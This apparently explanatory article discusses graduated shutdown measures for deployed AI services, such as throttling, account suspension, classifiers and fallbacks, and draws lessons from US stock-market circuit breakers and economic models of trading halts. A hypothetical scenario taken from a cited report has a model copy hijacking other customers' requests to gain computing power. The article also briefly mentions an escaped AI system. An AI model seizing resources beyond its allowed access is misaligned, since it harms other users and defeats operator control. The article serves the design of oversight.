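# Designing graduated rather than total shutdown mechanisms for deployed AI systems

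## What it means to shut down an AI service in part

When a deployed AI system causes harm, or may be about to, its operator can end all use of it, which is a total shutdown. The operator can also restrict the service in part, for instance by refusing requests on one subject, suspending one group of customers or slowing the service for everyone. A graduated shutdown is a prepared series of increasingly severe restrictions, with total shutdown as the last step.

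Public debate mostly concerns the "kill switch", the popular name for any means of stopping an AI system quickly, which is modelled on industrial shutdown systems. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process once they detect hazardous conditions. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, compares the idea to the one big switch in a factory and calls the AI version "more of an aspiration than a reality". Despite its name, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require developers to be able to throttle and suspend their systems as well as shut them down.

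### How a model reaches its users

A large language model consists of weights, the many numbers that a developer sets by training. Running the trained model on new input is called inference, and for the largest models it happens on specialised processors in data centres. Most users don't have a copy of the weights. They send text to the servers through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program makes requests of another, or through a website or app that does this for them. Each request is linked to an account, where the operator can see who is paying and how much they may use.

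Many models also have tools, such as web search, code execution or email. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the model only produces a request to use a tool. A separate program, which holds the necessary passwords, carries out the request. An agent is a system that uses tools in this way to perform multi-step tasks with little supervision. Other firms also build products on the API, so someone may use a model inside a help desk or a spreadsheet without knowing whose model it is. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore distinguishes three roles, often held by different parties: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it or builds it into a product, and the end user.

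Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, has all these parts. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, customers can reach it through Anthropic's API or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs, block some requests about cybersecurity and biology, though another Claude model can usually answer instead. Approved customers can use Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those classifiers. Anthropic kept this division in the successor, described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

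| Part of the service | What someone can switch off there | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One version of the model, everywhere | Other versions; actions an agent's program has already begun |
| Servers | The machines, their network link or their power | Copies of the model on other servers |
| API | Part of the volume, through a lower cap on requests | Every kind of use, at a slower rate |
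| Safety classifiers | One subject, such as biology | All other subjects |
| Accounts | One customer or class of customers | Everyone else, and perhaps the same person under a new account |
| Tools | Web access, code execution or email | Conversation; an agent's program may try another route |
| Other firms' products | One firm's access | Direct customers and the customers of other firms |

Much of this can be done with existing technology. Ansari reports that Anthropic's published limits range from 50 requests a minute for its lowest tier of API customers to 4,000 for a high tier, so throttling a customer only requires changing a number. The company's usage policy already provides for throttling, then suspending, then terminating an account. The classifiers also work across sales channels: AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the same blocks for customers who reach Fable 5 through its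 servers. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found that fifteen rely on technology now in production at large providers. But these methods assume that the deployer cooperates, since someone who can retrain the model may be able to remove safeguards inside it.

Physical measures are cruder and, for a government, slower. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that US authorities could not quickly and lawfully stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. One obstacle is on-site backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events when their grid connection failed. An operator that controls its own servers can stop a system much more easily, but only the copies it runs.

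### Five kinds of "deployment correction"

The idea of preparing partial shutdowns for AI models took its present form in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, started from the observation that tests before release will miss some dangers. Users find new ways to combine a model with other software, and developers keep updating models after release. The report adapts the practice of incident response in cybersecurity, and takes many of its tools from an earlier 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. It sorts twenty measures into five kinds:

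- Limits on users: the developer bars particular people or groups, or keeps access open only for an approved list such as emergency services.
- Limits on frequency: the developer caps the number of prompts that a customer may send in an hour.
- Limits on capabilities or features: a filter removes dangerous outputs, for example the genome sequences of viruses.
- Limits on uses: the terms of service forbid applications in which a failure could do serious harm, such as self-driving cars.
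- Model shutdown: the developer takes the model off the market, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay, which it withdrew after 16 hours because of toxic output.

Developers can combine these measures, choosing both which users to restrict and which model to give them. Suppose someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues would have the company call an emergency meeting, keep the model running for a list of safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the fault.

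The five kinds have no fixed order. Total shutdown clearly belongs at the top, but the order below it depends on the danger and on who relies on the service. A cap of a few prompts an hour for everyone could hurt far more people than a complete block on questions about viruses, and would do less to stop a patient user who has one dangerous question. A frequency limit suits harms that grow with volume, such as mass disinformation. Somebody therefore has to arrange the tools into steps for each kind of danger.

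All of this assumes that the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot enforce restrictions on copies that other people run. Nor can the developer enforce them on copies run from stolen weights.

### What a scheme has to fix in advance

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers who want kill switches have not made clear who decides, what gets shut down and when a shutdown is justified. A graduated scheme has to settle these questions of authority, scope and trigger at every step, along with duration, fallback, escalation and reopening.

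*Deployment corrections* gives a hypothetical example of a partial shutdown. A user asks one running copy of a model to develop an antiviral drug, and the copy starts intercepting other customers' requests so that it can use their computing power. Those customers get irrelevant answers and mark them as unsatisfactory. The trigger (the measured condition or finding that sets off a restriction) is a 3% rate of unsatisfactory answers. The scope (what the restriction covers) is the whole API except for a short list of essential users. No person has to approve the restriction.

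The essential users keep getting wrong answers, and staff conclude that something has hacked the service. The next step is escalation, which means moving to a more severe restriction. (Cybersecurity staff also use the word for passing an alert up to their superiors.) Authority determines who may order it. The chief executive is asleep, but the response plan lets the head of the security team on duty shut the model down alone. A fallback is whatever takes over the work. It would usually be an older model, but the company withholds its older models until it has tested whether they behave in the same way. That test is also part of reopening, which is the procedure and conditions for lifting a restriction.

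The scenario does not specify how long the restriction lasts. A restriction that expires unless renewed forces a review, while under one that lasts until further notice, whoever wants it lifted has to make the case. Older law offers a model for setting a time limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency can issue certain emergency orders without first going to court, but they last at most sixty days, as Perez notes.

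Whether a trigger should act automatically depends on how fast the harm becomes irreversible. A filter has to block a pathogen design before the text reaches the user, so it can't wait for a human decision. People have to judge dangers for which nobody set a threshold. The authority to intervene can also be given to many people. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord that pauses the work, and O'Brien and colleagues mention that Amazon lets support staff withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects.

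A fallback can be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. On Fable 5, a customer can set the API to resend refused requests to another model automatically, and Anthropic does not charge for a request refused before any output. Some substitutions still fail. For example, a product that sends long texts will break if the replacement accepts only shorter ones.

Perez thinks reopening receives the least attention in current rules on stopping AI. There is more experience with restarts in medicine. AstraZeneca paused a vaccine trial in 2020 when a participant fell ill. In such cases, an independent board can recommend a restart, a continued stop, or a slow restart with more testing. O'Brien and colleagues add that regulators in five countries had to approve the continuation of one of the company's trials, which suggests that a careful reopening can take a long time.

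### Stopping too little and stopping too much

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the simple argument for an off switch assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components within reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. An operator that misjudges any of these may stop too little or too much.

Perez illustrates both errors with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the button. He died ten days later. But an emergency stop is abrupt and can throw riders off their feet, so Washington's transit authority at first avoided drawing attention to its buttons. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.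 A sudden stop is more dangerous in a chemical plant, where it can release the gas that the operators want to contain.

Failures to stop AI systems seem to be common. Perez had two language models from rival companies independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system, even after the harm had become public. Some of those harms were small or already over, so the figure doesn't measure how many stops would have been justified.

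Stopping too much of a service can also harm people. A total shutdown can break every product built on a model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. Partial measures produce the same error on a smaller scale when a safeguard wrongly blocks a harmless request or user, which is called a false positive. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

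These errors are harder to balance when the only choices are "on" and "off." Suppose a possible harm would do 1,000 units of damage, and a total shutdown would prevent all of it but do 100 units of damage itself. Shutting down is then worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds 10%, so at 5% an operator with no other option should wait. A restriction that does 5 units of damage and prevents half the harm is worthwhile once the chance exceeds 1%, so an operator who has that option can act earlier, on weaker evidence.

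On the same figures, once the restriction exists, total shutdown is the better choice only above 19%. Between 10% and 19%, the operator restricts a service it would previously have shut down. This is sensible if the restriction prevents half the harm, but a serious mistake if it prevents much less.

A company that stops a service loses revenue and perhaps customers, while much of the harm the service does falls on other people. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that the incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to act more readily when they can take smaller steps, and recommend a low threshold for gentle responses and a high one for severe ones. They support this more with reasoning than with data. Microsoft's quick withdrawal of Tay is consistent with their argument, since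 few other products can have depended on a chatbot that was 16 hours old.

An intermediate step can go unused even when it is required and causes little disruption. For example, a pilot whose approach to the runway is unstable is supposed to break off and try again, which takes a little extra time and fuel. According to a study that Perez cites, pilots do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

### The comparison with stock exchanges

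Stock exchanges are the natural place to look for experience, because they have run tiered, automatic halts since 1988 and have revised them repeatedly. A trading halt is a temporary stop to buying and selling, in one security or in a whole market. A market circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move by a set amount. The magnet effect is the tendency of prices to move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt. O'Brien and colleagues mention market circuit breakers as a precedent for automated systems that fail too fast for people to follow, as when a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012. The comparison is limited because a price is a single number that everyone can see immediately, whereas signs of harm from an AI model are often private, late and open to dispute. Each lesson from exchanges therefore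 needs a separate argument for why it applies to AI.

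## How stock exchanges came to halt trading in tiers

US stock exchanges adopted tiered halts because of the crash of October 1987. On Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by almost 23%. The markets came closest to breaking down the next day, according to *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Trading stopped in many individual stocks because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. Several markets for options and futures (contracts whose value depends on share prices) suspended trading at midday without coordinating with one another. Rumours spread that some clearing houses, which guarantee that both sides of a trade get what they are owed, had failed. Prices rallied in the afternoon, and the markets stayed open.

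A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that markets under enough strain will stop even if no one halts them. It recommended planned halts, coordinated across all the markets, in place of "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". Regulators wanted trading to stop in an orderly way and traders to have time to find out what was going on. They were not trying to keep prices from falling to a new level.

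### Fixed thresholds and the halt of October 1997

The first rules took effect in October 1988. If the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, all US markets for stocks, options and stock index futures would halt for one hour. If it fell 400 points, they would halt for two hours. At the time, these thresholds equalled falls of 12% and 19%. The government working group that proposed them expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds in line with share prices.

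The thresholds nevertheless stayed the same for more than eight years while share prices rose. By July 1996, 250 points was a fall of only 4.5%, and 400 points was 7%. That autumn, a 4.1% drop would have stopped trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges halved the length of the halts in 1996 but waited until early 1997 to raise the thresholds to 350 and 550 points.

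The 350-point threshold for halting trading was too low. On October 27, 1997, worries about a financial crisis in Asia pushed the Dow down 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which triggered a 30-minute halt, the first under the rule. The Dow had fallen 4.54%, a level it had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the index was down 550 points. That triggered a one-hour halt, which ended trading for the day because the market closes at 4 p.m.

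SEC staff interviewed the most active trading firms and found that the 30-minute halt had been harmless but not very useful. Most firms had their traders wait. Reopening went smoothly, and over 82% of the stocks in the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies, were trading again on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) within four minutes. The early close was more costly. One firm lost over $1 million because it could not close out an options position, and staff thought such losses could have been severe on a day when many options expire.

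Almost every firm also believed that the 550-point threshold had a magnet effect, drawing prices toward it, because traders could see that reaching it would end trading for the day. S&P 500 stocks fell by 0.10% a minute after the reopening, compared with 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the halt. Some selling seems to have moved to the futures market, where orders went through faster, and share prices followed futures down. But the fall did not speed up steadily as the threshold approached, and the SEC staff thought that one event could not settle the question. They found less sign of a magnet effect at 350 points, where the Dow had come within seven points of the threshold at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered by about 70 points.

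In April 1998 the SEC approved thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which the NYSE would convert into points every quarter. The length of a halt now depended on the time of day. A 10% fall would stop trading for an hour before 2 p.m., for half an hour between 2 and 2:30, and not at all after that. This protected the normal close, because funds and many contracts use closing prices to settle what people owe each other. It also fitted the SEC's view, stated in testimony that year, that "markets operate best when they are open" and that halts were for very rare occasions.

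### The flash crash and price bands for single stocks

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the market fell by 9% and rebounded, mostly within minutes. Shares in some sound companies, such as the consultancy Accenture, briefly traded for a cent. The market-wide rule did not halt trading, because its lowest threshold was 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have triggered a halt, because that threshold applied only before 2:30 p.m. and the Dow reached its low at about 2:45.

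Regulators responded to this "flash crash" by adding halts for single stocks. Under the 2010 version, a stock stopped trading for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. Moise (2023) lists the problems: too many halts in large stocks, halts set off by erroneous trades, and poor reopening auctions (in which an exchange collects buy and sell orders and executes them together at one price). An erroneous trade could halt a stock because the rule acted only after the trade had happened.

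The replacement, called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), prevents the trade instead. The SEC approved it in May 2012, and exchanges began using it in 2013. The LULD Plan Operating Committee, the body of exchange representatives that runs the system, describes the method in its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). A computer system calculates a reference price for each stock, the average price of trades over the last five minutes, and sets a band around it. The band is 5% either way for large companies' shares that cost more than $3, and 10% for most others above that price. Cheaper stocks have wider bands.

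Suppose the reference price of a large company's stock is $25. Trades may take place only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, the stock enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds. If buyers take the shares on offer in that time, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues. Otherwise the stock pauses for five minutes and then reopens by auction. The bands for large companies double during the last 25 minutes of the day, which makes a pause near the close less likely.

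Each stock therefore has a small graduated system of its own, and the mildest steps are usually enough. In 2025 stocks and funds entered the limit state 97,195 times but paused only 10,763 times, so about eight times out of nine the problem cleared within 15 seconds. There were about 43 pauses a day among more than 10,000 securities, and the rest kept trading.

### The three market-wide tiers

The SEC revised the market-wide rule when it approved the price bands. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) describes the changes, which were meant to suit fast electronic trading. The SEC lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%, changed the halts at the two lower levels to 15 minutes, and replaced the Dow with the S&P 500 as the benchmark. Exchanges now recalculate the thresholds every day.

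If the S&P 500 closes at 5,000, these are the rules for the next day:

| Level | Fall from the last close | Index value | If reached before 3:25 p.m. | If reached from 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 4,650 | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 2 | 13% | 4,350 | All trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 4,000 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

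If the index falls to 4,650 at 11:00 a.m., all US stock and options trading stops until 11:15, when the exchanges start to reopen each stock under their own auction rules. Levels 1 and 2 can each stop trading only once a day, so if the index recovers to 4,700 and then falls back to 4,650, trading continues. The next halt comes at 4,350. If the index first reaches 4,650 at 3:30 p.m., trading continues until the normal close unless the index falls to 4,000.

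If the index ends that day at 4,500, the next day's thresholds are 4,185, 3,915 and 3,600. Resetting the thresholds daily solves the problem of 1997, but it does not halt trading during slow declines. An index that lost 6% every day for a week would lose more than a quarter of its value without a market-wide halt.

### August 24, 2015

Both kinds of halt ran into trouble on Monday, August 24, 2015, after sharp falls in share prices abroad. An SEC staff research note, reprinted in summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, describes that morning. Before stock trading began, futures on the S&P 500 fell 5%, the most the rules allowed, and trading in them paused from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened at 9:30 down 5.2%. It was down 7.8% by 9:35 and back above its opening price by 9:40.

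A 7% fall in the S&P 500 would have halted the whole market, but the official index fell by only 5.2% because many of the prices in it were out of date. On volatile days the NYSE opened stocks partly by hand, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. For the others, the index provider was still using Friday's closing prices, although the same shares were already trading for less on other exchanges. SPY's holdings, valued at live prices, fell by 8%. It's hard to know whether a halt would have helped. A halt starting at 9:35 would have lasted until 9:50, but SPY had already recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

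The price bands, on the other hand, set off 1,278 halts in one day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves, accounted for 1,058 of the halts. Those halts affected only 327 products, which were each halted more than three times on average.

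Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This is difficult when many of the holdings are not trading, and at the opening nearly half were not. But the slow start at the NYSE can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 also swung wildly, and Nasdaq opens its stocks electronically at 9:30. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses in funds to a spike in trading volume and a withdrawal of the orders that usually absorb it. In the opening minutes, the number of fund shares offered or sought near the current price was over 90% below normal. A five-minute pause did not necessarily bring those orders back, and a fund that reopened without them could soon hit its band again.

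In its summary of the staff note, the law firm Katten highlighted the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges. Several rule changes followed. The index provider began to use prices from all exchanges, so that a slow opening at one would no longer hide a fall. When a stock opens without a trade, exchanges now use the previous day's close to set its first price band of the day. They had used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, which could be far from any sensible price on a morning with few orders.

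In January 2017, the SEC approved a change to how paused stocks reopen. Until then, if the exchange that listed a stock could not reopen it within ten minutes, other exchanges could resume trading it. Now the stock stays paused everywhere until its listing exchange reopens it. The listing exchanges also agreed on a common auction procedure, which widens the range of acceptable prices step by step until buy and sell orders can be matched.

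### Drills, reviews and the overnight market

The 7% threshold triggered trading halts for the first time in March 2020, on four days. The halts mostly worked. Exchange staff and regulators were already on a conference call before each one began, and trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped on time. But about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had started, and the exchanges had to cancel them.

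The NYSE then asked the SEC to make the rule permanent. The SEC held up the first proposal because it did not require continuing review of the design or require the NYSE itself to take part in tests. The NYSE added both requirements, and the SEC approved the rule in March 2022, although it considered the evidence inconclusive on whether halts calm markets. An advisory subcommittee had suggested raising the lowest threshold to 10%, citing China's experience with a 7% limit. The exchanges kept 7% after a study found that the S&P 500 had fallen that far within a day only 16 times since 1962.

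Under the 2022 order, important trading firms must take part in an industry-wide test at least once a year. Each must attest that it can receive the messages that stop and restart trading, process market data and send orders after a halt, or report which of these failed. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced a test for April 11, a Saturday, when the markets are closed. After any real halt, the exchanges have six months to send the SEC an analysis with recommendations. They must also review the rule whenever the market falls by more than 5%, even if trading doesn't halt.

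Coordination with the futures market has also improved. Since October 2020, futures on the S&P 500 have reopened five minutes before the end of a 15-minute halt, which gives stock traders a price to go by. In 2022 the SEC noted a weakness in the index itself. All three data centres that calculated it belonged to the same provider, which promised to arrange an independent backup.

The latest revision covers overnight trading, which several US exchanges began offering from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. on December 6, 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026) reports. Brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of total volume in the second quarter of 2026. Because there were so few buyers and sellers, the exchanges chose simpler rules, which the SEC approved in its *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*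 (2026). Most stocks may trade within a fixed band of 20% around their daytime and early evening prices. Trading does not pause automatically when a price reaches the edge of the band, and the order adds no overnight version of the market-wide tiers.

The exchange that lists a stock can still halt trading in it at its own discretion, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the night. This is because the exchanges expect too few overnight orders for a reliable reopening auction, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). They plan to collect data and replace these rules by the end of 2027, probably with bands that move with the price.

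### What carries over to AI services

An AI company that restricts a service after 500 dangerous requests in an hour would repeat the exchanges' mistake of 1988, because ordinary growth in use would eventually trigger the restriction. For common, minor harms, a better trigger is a share of all requests, such as the 3% rate of unsatisfactory answers in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario. A share is a poor trigger for rare, severe harms, because one usable design for a pathogen is equally dangerous however many requests the service receives. For those harms, the company needs a fixed threshold, perhaps of a single case.

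AI companies also have strong reasons to use narrow restrictions alongside broad ones. A company can refuse one answer or suspend one account without knowing whether the whole service is in danger, just as a price band can halt trading in one stock on an otherwise ordinary day. But the events of August 2015 show that restricting one part of a system can disrupt others that depend on it. Before a company suspends a model's web search, for example, it should know which customers' products will fail without it. The company should also check that its trigger uses live data from every route by which customers reach the model. Otherwise, the trigger may fail to detect a problem, as the S&P 500 index did.

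Coordination is harder to copy. US exchanges all answer to one regulator and halt together, but a user cut off by one AI company can turn to a competitor. This helps if the danger is a fault in the first company's model, because the competitor serves as a fallback. If the danger is the user, the restriction achieves little unless the competitor applies it too. A single company can at least coordinate its own sales channels, as Anthropic does with its safety classifiers.

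Trading halts and AI shutdowns differ most in how they end. Fifteen minutes can be enough for a market because traders mainly need information, and the auction then shows whether buyers and sellers can agree on a price. A faulty model doesn't improve while it is switched off, and an auction can't show whether it is safe, so its operator has to decide in advance which tests it must pass to restart. The overnight rules offer a useful precedent for the time before such tests exist. If nobody can reopen a service reliably, it stays closed until conditions improve.

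Of the exchanges' practices, drills need the least adaptation for AI. At a quiet hour, an AI company can use test accounts to check whether its cloud partners receive an order to stop, whether customers' software switches to the fallback model, and whether normal service resumes afterwards. The exchanges' duty to review large price falls that did not halt trading would also suit AI companies, which could examine incidents that nearly reached a trigger.

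## What models and laboratory markets predict about halts

In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the MIT economist Hui Chen says regulators have designed market halts largely by intuition and trial and error. Real halts are rare, and nobody can rerun a crash without the halt to see what would have changed. Economists have therefore studied halts in mathematical models, where they can add or remove the rule and compare the results, and in laboratory markets, where paid volunteers trade under different rules.

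### Why a pause might bring buyers back

In a crash, sellers want to trade quickly but buyers have a reason to wait. A buyer can send a market order, which trades at once at whatever price is available, or a limit order, which trades only at a stated price or better. *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (Greenwald and Stein, 1991) argues that neither kind of order lets traders account for everything they would need to know to reach the right price.

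Suppose a stock has fallen from $100 to $85, and a fund thinks it is worth $90. Sell orders are arriving rapidly and price reports are late. If the fund sends a market order, it might pay $80 or $95. A limit order at $90 rules out paying $95, but it may go through just after bad news has cut the stock's value to $75. So the fund doesn't buy. If other buyers do the same, the price falls further than the news justifies.

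Greenwald and Stein argue that a halt gives traders time to find out how many sell orders are waiting and where the price is likely to settle, so buyers can return with a fair idea of what they will pay. They limit this argument to properly designed halts during very large surges in trading. By their reasoning, a pause in which nobody learns anything would leave buyers as uncertain as before.

Halts look most useful when a price fall has no basis. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market receiving a stream of erroneous orders. With either a halt or a limit on how far prices could move, the price did not fall much, and it started to recover when the errors stopped.

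### Why traders might sell early

The main argument against halts is that the prospect of one can make traders sell sooner. Someone with many shares to sell usually spreads the sales over the day, because a large order pushes the price down. If a halt might cut the day short, the trader has a reason to sell more shares early, at a worse price. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed that this can increase the price swings that the rule is meant to reduce. The early selling can also trigger a halt that would not otherwise have happened.

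*Stock market circuit breakers*, a review for the UK government, points out that a halt rule can affect prices even if it never halts trading. Counting halts therefore does not measure the rule's full effect.

Subrahmanyam also modelled a halt that covers a main market and a smaller "satellite" market. Some traders move to the satellite in advance. Price swings then shrink on the main market and grow on the satellite, so a regulator who watched only the main market could wrongly conclude that the rule had calmed trading.

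### A worked example of the magnet effect

Suppose a trader wants to sell one share today, and so do 100 others. Rushing costs $2, because a hurried sale gets a worse price. Being locked in by a halt costs $10, because the price may fall further or the trader may need the cash. Waiting has an expected loss of $10 times the chance of a halt, so rushing is worthwhile if that chance is above 20%.

The chance of a halt depends on what the other traders do. In a simple example, it is 5% if none of them rushes to sell, and each one who does adds half a percentage point by pushing the price down.

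| Other traders who rush | Chance of a halt | Expected loss from waiting | Cost of rushing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $0.50 | $2 | Wait |
| 20 | 15% | $1.50 | $2 | Wait |
| 30 | 20% | $2.00 | $2 | Either |
| 40 | 25% | $2.50 | $2 | Rush |
| 100 | 55% | $5.50 | $2 | Rush |

If all the traders expect calm, they wait, and the market stays calm. If they all expect a panic, they rush, and a halt becomes likely. Each trader acts sensibly in both cases, but in the panic everyone pays $2 to avoid a risk that would have cost $0.50 if everyone had waited.

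With these numbers, panic takes hold once more than 30 traders rush. A fall in the price can lower that number. If it raises the starting chance of a halt from 5% to 15%, 10 rushing traders are enough to reach the 20% mark. If the starting chance is above 20%, a trader should rush even if everyone else stays calm, so panic is the only stable outcome. Panic therefore starts more easily as the price approaches the halt threshold.

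A shorter halt gives traders less reason to rush because being locked in costs them less. If that cost is $3 instead of $10, rushing is worthwhile only when the chance of a halt exceeds 67%. The chance never gets that high in this example, so a panic can't sustain itself. If AI users would rush at all, the same reasoning suggests that slowing a service should cause less of a rush than shutting it down.

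*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares this kind of selling to a bank run, in which people withdraw money because they expect others to. It describes halts as regulators' standard tool for containing runs in securities markets. The example above leaves out the possibility that a halt, though it can start a run, may also stop one that began for another reason.

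### A magnet effect without panic

The most detailed model, in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024, Journal of Finance), produces the magnet effect without panic or hidden information. An early draft with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) works through a numerical example.

The example covers one trading day and two investors, who can lend each other money and buy a stock that pays out at the end of the day. Both see the same news. The first investor has correct beliefs about the stock's prospects and starts with 90% of the wealth. The second is too pessimistic, by 2% a day. Because they disagree, the first investor borrows money to buy extra stock, and the pessimist sells short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Both adjust their positions as news arrives. The price is an average of their valuations,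 weighted by wealth, so the pessimist has little influence on it.

Now suppose that the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls by 5%. Neither investor can trade after that, so an optimist who still owed money or a pessimist who was still short could lose everything before trading resumed. Both must therefore settle their debts at the closing price and hold only stock. The pessimist agrees to hold only stock if the price is low enough by the pessimist's own valuation. The pessimist therefore sets the price alone at the moment of the halt, however small the pessimist's share of the wealth.

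Both investors anticipate this. Near the threshold, bad news lowers the stock's value and makes it more likely that the pessimist will soon set the price, so the news moves the price more than it would without the rule. The optimist also starts selling early to reduce debt.

A quarter of the way through the day, volatility (the typical size of price swings) reaches 6% a day at the threshold, almost twice the level without the rule. Three quarters of the way through, it reaches 4.5%, compared with 3% without the rule. The effect is smaller late in the day because a halt then keeps investors from trading for a shorter time. The rule has less effect on the price, lowering it by at most 1.2% at the earlier time and 0.3% at the later one.

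The rule raises volatility most when the pessimist is poor, because without a halt the price would hardly reflect the pessimist's view. The model also suggests that regulators can't rely on price records from before a halt rule existed. Those records would make halts look rarer than they will be, so regulators might set the threshold too close to normal prices.

The rule also has benefits, because it makes very large gaps between a day's highest and lowest prices less likely, and the closure stops the mistaken investor from losing more money. According to the 2024 version, whether people are better off overall depends on why they trade. A halt harms those who trade to share risk, such as a pension fund that needs to hold fewer shares after a fall, but it can protect those who bet on mistaken beliefs from their own trades. Overall welfare can fall if risk sharing is the more important motive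 and rise if betting on mistaken beliefs is.

The model assumes, by design, a market that works perfectly. Price reports are never late and buyers always know what they will pay, so the benefit that Greenwald and Stein describe can't arise. The model's halt also lasts until the end of the day, which happens only at the top tier of the US rule. The model is therefore better evidence that halts do harm than that the harm outweighs the benefit.

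Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on trading records for E-mini S&P 500 futures, which closely follow the index, from 2013, when the current US thresholds took effect, to 2020. Vereckey reports that the researchers measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the model predicts, volatility rose faster and faster as the market approached a threshold, trading volume increased, and the balance of price movements shifted towards falls.

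However, a market that has just fallen 5% is likely to be turbulent with or without a halt rule, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the threshold. The index also rarely comes close to falling 7% in a day, so there are few examples of the days on which the model's predictions are most distinctive.

### Triggers other than price

Chen told Vereckey that a threshold should be wide compared with a market's normal volatility, and that price alone is probably a poor trigger. He wants regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. He saw no obvious signs of it in March 2020 as the S&P 500 approached its threshold, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

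In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) model a market in which traders' expectations of a halt affect the price. In their model, halting trading at a price threshold raises volatility and pulls the price towards that threshold. They propose a trigger based on volatility instead, which reduces the rise in volatility.

The worked example suggests why. With a price trigger, every sale that lowers the price brings the halt closer. With a volatility trigger, an orderly fall of 7% might not. Suppose each rushing trader adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a halt, instead of 0.5. Even if all 100 rush, the chance is 15%, and waiting is still the better choice. Some of the effect would remain, because hurried selling is itself volatile.

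Low liquidity, when trades easily move the price, could also trigger a halt. *Optimal execution and speculation with trade signals* (2023) models a halt that begins when liquidity drops below a set level, and finds that this amounts to a cap on volatility. Officials could also decide case by case when to halt trading. *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 1999) cites a later model by Subrahmanyam in which such halts can work better than automatic ones, because officials can draw on more information.

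An AI operator could apply the same principle by choosing a trigger that users don't set off by reacting to it. Customers who hurry to finish work before an expected restriction will increase the number of requests, but not necessarily the share of answers that are dangerous.

### Experiments with student traders

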